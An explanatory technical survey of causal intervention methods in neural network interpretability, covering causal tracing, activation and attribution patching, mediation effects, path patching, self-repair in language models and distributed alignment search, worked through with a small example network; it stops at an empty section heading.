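In causal tracing, researchers damage a model's input and then look for an activation that can repair the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

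1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of such numbers.
3. In the restored run, they used the same noise but set one activation to its value from the clean run.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is the effect of the restored activation. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject as the model processes its last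 token.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this result depended on the noise. They wrote 145 pairs of matched prompts so that they could corrupt a prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. However, some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, showed a sharper peak with swapped tokens.

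A further experiment suggests why the results differ. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the correct name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. On clean prompts, these heads directed 0.58 of their attention to that name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the pattern held, with the two names exchanging roles. When they used noise, the heads split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that control the copying heads fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable pair exists.

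Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs together because restoring single ones had small effects. Zhang and Nanda also found that restoring a group of three, five or ten had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the individual effects, so the effect belongs to the group and can't be attributed to its middle layer.

The other choice is how to measure the output. An attention head that makes the correct answer less likely may not show up when the measure is probability. If corruption has already reduced the correct answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03. The difference between two logits has no lower bound, and using it revealed a harmful head that had not shown up with probability.

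Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy subject. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token of the prompt recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with at most 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore gave a sharper contrast between layers, which is easier to interpret but doesn't prove that the result is more accurate, since nobody knows the true location of the facts.

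### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. The opposite, noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. The corrupted activation can come from any contrasting prompt, so noising need not involve random noise.

Restoring tests sufficiency. The rest of the run starts from the corrupted input, so if the answer returns, restoring that one activation was enough to bring it back. Corrupting tests necessity. The rest of the run is intact, so if the answer disappears, the network couldn't produce it without the activation's original value. The two tests can give opposite results when a later component C depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

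| How C works | Restore only A in a corrupted run | Corrupt only A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | The answer stays wrong | The answer is lost |
| C needs only one of them | The answer returns | The answer survives |

The two warning flags from the loan example fit the second row. Switching on either flag is sufficient for a rejection when both are off, but neither flag is necessary when both are on. Backup heads create the same pattern in language models, so a study that only corrupts activations can underestimate a head's importance.

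*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simplified network. If several components each carry enough of the difference between two inputs to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, even if ablating any one doesn't. The effect of patching depends on how much a component's value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its value on a single input, and in general neither quantity bounds the other.

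Restoring an activation also restores the contributions of the earlier components that feed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting activations one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

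Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, because a successful patch doesn't rule out other components that would have worked equally well. Even then, whether a component counts as necessary depends on the replacement value. For the input (2, 2) in the example network, raising h₂ to 0.5 doesn't change the output, but raising it to 3 increases the output from 4 to 12.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions to study how language models read misleading code. They wrote 45 short Python programs in three versions: one whose code matched its comments and names, one with a changed comment or name, and one with changed code. Every version had the same number of tokens, so positions corresponded across prompts. They patched the residual stream at one layer and position from one version into another, in four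 models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the models had to predict a program's output, patches in early layers had an effect mainly at the changed words, patches in middle layers at a few intermediate tokens, and patches in late layers near the end of the prompt.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output:

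y_{h←v} − y ≈ (v − h) × ∂y/∂h

This method applies the input gradient from the earlier section to a hidden activation, and it fails for the same reason. At (3, 1), the gradient of y with respect to h₂ is 4. The estimate for zeroing h₂ is therefore (0 − 2) × 4 = −8, but the true change is −4, because k reaches zero when h₂ has fallen only halfway. Replacing h₂ with its mean or with its value from (4, 1) gives estimates of −3 and +4, which are both exact. At (2, 2), the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero for any replacement, although setting h₂ to 3 adds 8 to the output.

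Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. Still, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates was better than a slower search based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues suggest using the estimates to discard most connections, then testing the rest with real interventions. They also warn that the method fails completely if the output measure is a distance from the original output. That distance is at its minimum, zero, before any intervention, so its gradient is also zero.

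More recent work tries to correct the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of it to curvature and adds a second-order term, which needs one more calculation with second derivatives. The extra term would not help with h₂, because the example network consists of straight pieces and its second derivative is zero on each side of the bend. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components were responsible for 80% of the error in GPT-2. It therefore measures a few effects exactly, which would also work for h₂.

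The accuracy of the approximation depends on the model and the replacement value. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots, and in one of them the estimates had almost no correlation with the true effects (0.089). For one type of change to the input, the estimated effect was positive and the true one negative. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that predicted interchange effects well did much worse with zero ablation. One possible reason is that zero can be further from the activation's original value than other replacements are, as it was in the example network.

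### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. If facts were best edited where tracing locates them, the two should rise together. At layer 6, where the edit is usually made, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance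 in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive because the edits succeeded almost everywhere. The average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the failures there, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But they also found no relationship when they used stricter measures, such as whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts, or when they used other editing methods, a second model or a second dataset.

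Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. For instance, suppose the example network's clean input is (3, 1), with output 8, and its corrupted input is (2, 2), with output 4. The neuron h₁ is 4 on both inputs, so restoring it doesn't change the output, while restoring h₂ brings the output back to 8. But to make the network output 12 for (3, 1), one can set either h₂ to 3 or h₁ to 8. Tracing correctly identifies h₂ as the neuron that carries the difference between the two inputs, but that doesn't limit where else one could change the output.

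They also tried to bring the two closer together by changing the goal of the edit. Changing the goal to erasing or strengthening a fact made little difference. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the same condition as in causal tracing, but even then the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored at the edited layer, because edits at many other layers would also have succeeded.

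## Direct and indirect effects, and interventions on single connections

A cause can affect an outcome by more than one route. In a classic example, doctors suspect a contraceptive pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's direct effect is harmful, while its indirect effect is protective. The variable that the indirect effect passes through, in this case pregnancy, is called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, an online reissue of a 2001 paper) defines both effects for models of any mathematical form. Researchers can apply these definitions to a network to measure how much of its response to a changed input passes through a particular neuron or attention head.

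### Three effects of one change

Suppose we change the input from x* to x. Let Z be the mediator and Z_x the value it takes when the input is x. For a single case, the three effects are:

- **Total effect:** Y_x − Y_x*. We change the input and let everything respond.
- **Natural direct effect:** Y_{x, Z_x*} − Y_x*. We change the input but hold the mediator at the value it had before.
- **Natural indirect effect:** Y_{x*, Z_x} − Y_x*. We keep the old input but give the mediator the value it would have had under the new one.

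The direct and indirect effects both nest one intervention inside another, because we need one run to find the mediator's value and another to use it. The table shows the runs for the example network, with h₂ as the mediator, (3, 1) as the base input and (4, 1) as the source input.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | k | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | |
| Source input | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | +5 (total) |
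| Source input, h₂ held at 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 | +1 (direct) |
| Base input, h₂ set to 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | +4 (indirect) |

The last run is an ordinary interchange intervention. Its result, +4, is the indirect effect of the new input through h₂. It is also the total effect of changing h₂ from 2 to 3. Papers on ablation usually describe such effects in this second way, with the activation as the cause and the later layers as the mediators.

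Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. For example, a drug may give some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To measure the drug's indirect effect through aspirin, we would have to withhold the drug from each patient and give them the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. We can't know that amount for each patient because we can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

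A controlled direct effect is easier to measure in people than a natural direct effect, because the investigator chooses one value of the mediator and imposes it on everyone. The two effects can differ. Pearl imagines a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when treated with the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. If the investigator gives the patient aspirin in both conditions, the controlled direct effect is positive. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables constant can't block the direct route.

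### When the parts do not add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they would not if the output were h₁ × k instead of h₁ + 4k. The base input would then give 4 × 1 = 4 and the source input 5 × 2 = 10, so the total effect would be 6. Changing the input while holding h₂ at 2 gives 5 × 1 = 5, a direct effect of 1. Setting only h₂ to its source value gives 4 × 2 = 8, an indirect effect of 4. The remaining 1 is an interaction, which arises only when h₁ and k both rise.

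The controlled direct effect now depends on the value we choose for h₂. It is 0 if we hold h₂ at 0, 1 if we hold it at 2, and 2 if we hold it at 3. In the original network, it was 1 in all three cases.

Pearl proves that, with or without an interaction, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. With h₂ held at 3, going back from the source input to the base input lowers the output from 10 to 8, so the total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. According to *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026), adding a single product of treatment and mediator to a linear model is enough to break this symmetry.

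The interaction also makes the result of activation patching depend on the direction of the patch. Putting the source value of h₂ into the base run raises the output by 4, but putting the base value into the source run lowers it by 5, because the second patch also removes the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives this decomposition for transformers and measures the correlation between estimates with and without the interaction. It was 0.996 on a grammatical agreement task but only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. A patching score can therefore depend heavily on the state of the rest of the network.

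### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Their intervention replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined an effect as the proportional change in the ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

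They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, replacing stereotypically male professions with "woman". The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest GPT-2 model. The effect was only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training.

The indirect effect of a neuron was measured by keeping the word "nurse" in the input but giving the neuron the activation it had for "man". Setting about 4% of the neurons this way was enough to match the effect of setting all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The design of the experiment partly explains this, because the intervention swaps a word and the embedding of that word has to carry the difference.

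For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The intervention changed "she" to "he". Setting the attention weights of ten heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as setting those of all 144, and the first six heads they selected were all in two middle layers. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. They call this surprising in such a nonlinear model, and the definitions don't guarantee it for other heads or prompts.

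They also concluded that neurons act synergistically. In GPT-2 small, the effects of setting neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while setting them all at once had an effect of 112.3. But their measure exaggerates the contrast. Suppose two neurons add independently to the logits, and each doubles the ratio of "he" to "she". Each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple the ratio, which is an effect of 3. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons interact.

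### Changing what one component receives

Setting an activation changes it for every component that reads it. To study a single connection, such as the one from x₁ to h₂, we can replace the mechanism h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with h₂ = ReLU(4 − x₂), while h₁ still reads the true value of x₁. On the base input (3, 1), h₂ becomes 3 and the output is 12. If we instead change only what h₁ reads, h₁ becomes 5 and the output is 9.

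An intervention on a connection is a soft intervention on the component at its receiving end. It fixes one argument of that component's mechanism and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Pearl uses the same construction to define path-specific effects, which are transmitted only along a chosen set of paths. Each mechanism on those paths receives new values through them and old values from everywhere else. Pearl points out that such an intervention can't always be expressed as setting a variable. For example, stopping a drug from causing headaches does not set "headache" to zero, because patients still get headaches for other reasons.

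Because the components of a transformer share one residual stream, a head in an early layer has connections to a very large number of later components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test these connections separately. The method measures how much a sender, which is one attention head, affects the output through a receiver, which can be an input to a later head or the final state of the stream:

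1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original values, let the MLPs respond, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the output.

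Freezing the other heads in step 2 prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. The MLPs still respond, so a "direct" connection in this method can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads, which is a looser meaning of "direct" than Pearl's.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. It has four paths, and its output becomes

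f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are copies of the same input. To test the claim that f₁ does not use the output of f₀, we replace only x₃ with a different input and check whether the result changes. Patching the node f₀ would also replace x₁, so it could not test that claim.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In the standard explanation, an earlier head records at each position which token came before, and the induction head uses this record to find the token to copy. Working with a two-layer transformer, they kept the original text on the paths in this explanation and fed an unrelated text into all other paths to the induction heads. The explanation accounted for 28.2% of those heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths that carry a token's own identity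 through the first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The standard explanation was right about which heads matter but omitted many of the connections they use.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops at "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. For the second prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer.

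Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. When the receiver was the final state of the stream, intervening on three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads mostly attend to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, so they were called name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

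The next step was to find out what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". An attention head uses a query, computed at the current position, to select which earlier positions to attend to. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the subject, "John". Patching into the inputs of those four heads then identified heads that detect a repeated name. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

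Further interchange interventions showed what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that differed only in the order of the names or only in which name was repeated. Reversing the information about position changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the information about the name itself lowered it only to 1.77. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred. As this explanation predicts, the model makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well, preferring the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally.

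The circuit alone reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, a score that later proved very sensitive to the ablation method. To test whether the circuit was missing anything, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, found by searching for the largest gap, the results differed by up to 3.09, almost the whole original logit difference, so the full model clearly has other ways to do the task.

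### When later layers compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, supplied most of the answer, and the negative name movers suppressed it less. They suggested that the cause might be dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and could train a model to work despite missing components.

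McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so the behaviour doesn't require dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect was what the layer's output added to that logit with every other layer held at its original value. The total effect was how much the logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recomputed the later layers.

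For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation also damages later layers that depend on the ablated one. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs.

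McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a small model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. Suppose u is 3. In the erasure version, f is always −x, so y is 0 whether x is 3 or 0. In the self-repair version, f is 0 when x has its normal value of 3 but becomes 3 if we change x, so setting x to 0 leaves y at 3. The total effect of ablating x is zero in both versions, although x contributes 3 to the sum.

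*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes experiments that ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in the later layers of every model family, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct logit rose after the ablation.

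Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The offset also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, the stream shrank on 91% of tokens when the output was resampled and on all tokens when it was set to zero.

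They traced more of the compensation to small numbers of neurons that counteract the ablated head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

### Opposition in the intact network

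Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that such opposition is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But GPT-2, the model in which the backup heads were found, does not show the pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

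In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested directly whether compensating components switch on after an ablation or were already active. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the values of these core neurons in steps, from normal to those on the paired statement, instead of deleting the neurons. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the paired value.

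At each dose, they measured the contribution of later components to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on should contribute little until the core signal is weak enough and then rise. A component that always opposes the core should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here γ is negative for components that work against the core, which the paper calls counterweights. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In the circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

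Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a standing opposition that ablation releases. Their results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested, but don't establish that one explanation covers all self-repair. They chose the 81 components for writing words related to truth or falsity, and their main experiments cover a single task. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow a straight line. They also found that the division by the stream's size explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because moving a neuron towards its opposite value need not shrink the stream the way deleting a head does.

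### Which effect to report

An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation needs the total effect, because the deployed model will compensate for the missing head as it does in the ablation experiment. To explain how the intact model produced an answer, a researcher needs the direct effect and the effects along particular paths, with other components held at the values they had in that run. The total and direct effects can differ widely. For example, ablating the name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, even though they are the main source of the correct name in the intact model. Finding that removing a component has no effect therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

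The direct effect can't replace the total effect. In Chinchilla, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they influence the output through later layers. A large direct effect can also overstate a component's role if later neurons cancel most of it. Reporting both effects reveals compensation that would be missed by reporting only one, and path patching can then show where the compensation comes from.

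Rushing and Nanda consider the problem less serious for a researcher who only wants to find the important parts of a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after ablation because repair is mostly incomplete. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, since a heavily repaired head may be left out while a less important one is included.

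McGrath and colleagues suggest that we could use Halpern's account of actual causes, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values, to determine which component was responsible for an output. In the self-repair version of their small model, the actual value of f was 0. If we hold f at 0 and set x to 0, y falls from 3 to 0, so x was a cause of the output even though ablating x alone leaves y unchanged.

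## Changing a mechanism or a direction instead of fixing a neuron

The order of two hard interventions doesn't matter if they set different variables, but if they set the same variable, only the last one takes effect. On the input (3, 1) of the example network, do(h₁ = 5) and do(h₂ = 0) together give an output of 5 in either order. Performing do(h₂ = 0) and then do(h₂ = 3) gives 12, the same as do(h₂ = 3) alone.

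The laws are useful when a researcher wants to change something other than a neuron, such as a quantity the network spreads over several neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide which other operations still count as setting a variable.

### Operations that reuse the old mechanism

Soft interventions, which replace a mechanism with another function, also satisfy both laws because each one discards the previous mechanism. For example, replacing h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) lowers the output for (3, 1) from 8 to 4.

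Geiger and colleagues define a wider class of operations, called interventionals, which turn the old mechanism into a new one. "Add 1 to whatever h₂ would have been" is an interventional, and so is "reverse the value" for a variable that is either 0 or 1. Reversing twice restores the original mechanism, so reversal breaks the second law, under which two reversals would have the same effect as one.

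We can't always distinguish the two classes with a single experiment. Adding 1 to h₂ once has the same result as a soft intervention that replaces its mechanism with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1. This is why adding noise to an activation once can look like a soft intervention. We can tell them apart by repeating the operation, because making the same replacement again changes nothing, while adding 1 again brings the total increase to 2.

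### Setting one digit of a number

Some interventionals do obey both laws. The example in *Causal Abstraction* is an operation that fixes one digit of a whole number:

new X = X − d × 10ᵖ + q × 10ᵖ

Here p is the digit's place, counted from 0 on the right, d is the digit now in that place, and q is the new digit. Suppose X is 482. Setting the tens digit to 5 gives 452, and then setting the units digit to 7 gives 457. The reverse order also gives 457. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 9 gives 492, the same result as setting it directly to 9.

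A hard intervention on X can't fix the tens digit and leave the other digits unchanged for every input, because it fixes all the digits at once. But if we rewrite the model with one variable per digit, fixing the tens digit is an ordinary hard intervention on one of the new variables.

Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations an intervention algebra if the operations combine in the same way as hard interventions, and they prove that the two laws guarantee this. Suppose we can sort the operations into groups, so that operations in the same group override one another and operations in different groups can be applied in either order. We then treat each group as a variable and each operation in it as one of that variable's values. In any sequence of operations, we delete those that a later one overrides and put the rest in a standard order. The result is a hard intervention, which is a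 list with at most one value for each variable, such as "tens = 9, units = 7".

The same proof covers soft interventions, where the redefined variable is "the mechanism of h₂" and its values are functions. This variable resembles the switch that Pearl added to a causal diagram to represent an action.

The theorem covers only how operations combine. For example, fixing the tens digit of an activation obeys both laws, but nobody expects a network to compute with the decimal digits of its activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the usefulness of any set of variables as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

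### A quantity stored across two neurons

We can obtain operations that obey the laws by translating the model's variables into new ones without losing information. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this a "recarving" of the variables. To intervene, we translate the activations into the new variables, set one of them, and translate back.

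In the example network, h₁ is x₁ + x₂ and h₂ is x₁ − x₂ whenever x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The alternative variables from the earlier example, p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, are then 2x₁ and 2x₂. So p depends only on x₁, while each neuron depends on both inputs. Researchers call a weighted combination of neurons, such as p, a direction in activation space.

Suppose we want to give the base input (3, 1) the x₁ of the source input (2, 2). If the swap works, the output should be 3, which is the network's output on (2, 1).

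| Taken from (2, 2) | h₁ | h₂ | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| h₁ | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| h₂ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both neurons | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The direction p | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the last row, p takes the source's value of 4 while q keeps the base's value of 2, so h₁ is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and h₂ is (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The input (2, 1) produces these same activations. A researcher who swapped only neurons would wrongly conclude that the hidden layer doesn't keep x₁ separate from x₂.

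The result depends on what we set and also on what we hold fixed. If we set p to 4 but hold h₁ at 4 instead of holding q, then h₂ becomes 0 and the output is 4. If we instead hold h₂ at 2, then h₁ becomes 2 and the output is 6. An instruction to set p is therefore incomplete until we name the other new variables.

The swap also fails when x₁ is smaller than x₂. For the input (1, 2), the ReLU makes h₂ zero, so p is 3 instead of 2. Moving that p into the run on (3, 1) gives an output of 2.5, but the output on (1, 1) is 2.

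### Learning the direction by gradient descent

In a large network, nobody can find such combinations by looking at the weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, to learn them. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be using, with a named intermediate variable. The search then works as follows:

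1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Take a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable set to its value on the source input, and record the answer.
3. Rotate the network's activations into new coordinates, replace the chosen coordinates with those from the source run, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

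Step 3 is a distributed interchange intervention. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses the version with a single direction, which we can write as

new h = b + [a · (s − b)] a

where b and s are the activations on the base and source inputs. The vector a has length 1 and points along the direction, and the dot product measures how far the two inputs differ along it. For p, both entries of a are 1/√2. The difference s − b is (0, −2), so the formula subtracts 1 from each neuron and gives (3, 1), as in the table. The 2023 paper calls this operation soft because part of the base activation survives. In the later terminology it is an interventional, and it obeys both laws because it sets one coordinate of a translated model.

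The first test used a small network that received four objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The hypothesis was that the network follows an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues scored each method by the share of swaps after which the network gave the algorithm's answer, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. In the first layer, DAS reached 100%, while a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. In the third layer, DAS reached at most 53%, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

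A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the dimensions contain only the named variable. In a second test, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". Swapping 256 dimensions in layer 9 transferred the relation between the two words with 100% accuracy. But Geiger and colleagues could split those dimensions almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the swap had transferred the relation by transferring the two words. The same kind of split failed in the network that compared objects, which suggests that it stored whether two objects matched without storing which objects they were.

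They also ran DAS on networks with random weights that had never learned the task. It couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They treat the experiment as a check that DAS can't construct new behaviour from random structure. The results from the small networks support this, but those from the large ones indicate that a search over enough dimensions can find directions that control the output without any learned mechanism behind them.

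The restriction to rotations can also make the search miss a variable. Suppose the network stored 2h₂ instead of h₂, and the next neuron halved it. We would read x₁ by weighting the two stored values 2 to 1, but to change x₁ without changing x₂, we would have to move them in the ratio 1 to 2. A rotation uses the same direction for reading and changing, so it can't swap x₁ exactly, although a more general translation could. Geiger and colleagues note that the method is well defined for other invertible translations but harder to run efficiently. *Interpretability at Scale* removes a different limitation by learning how many dimensions a variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial.

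### Comparing directions, neurons and learned features

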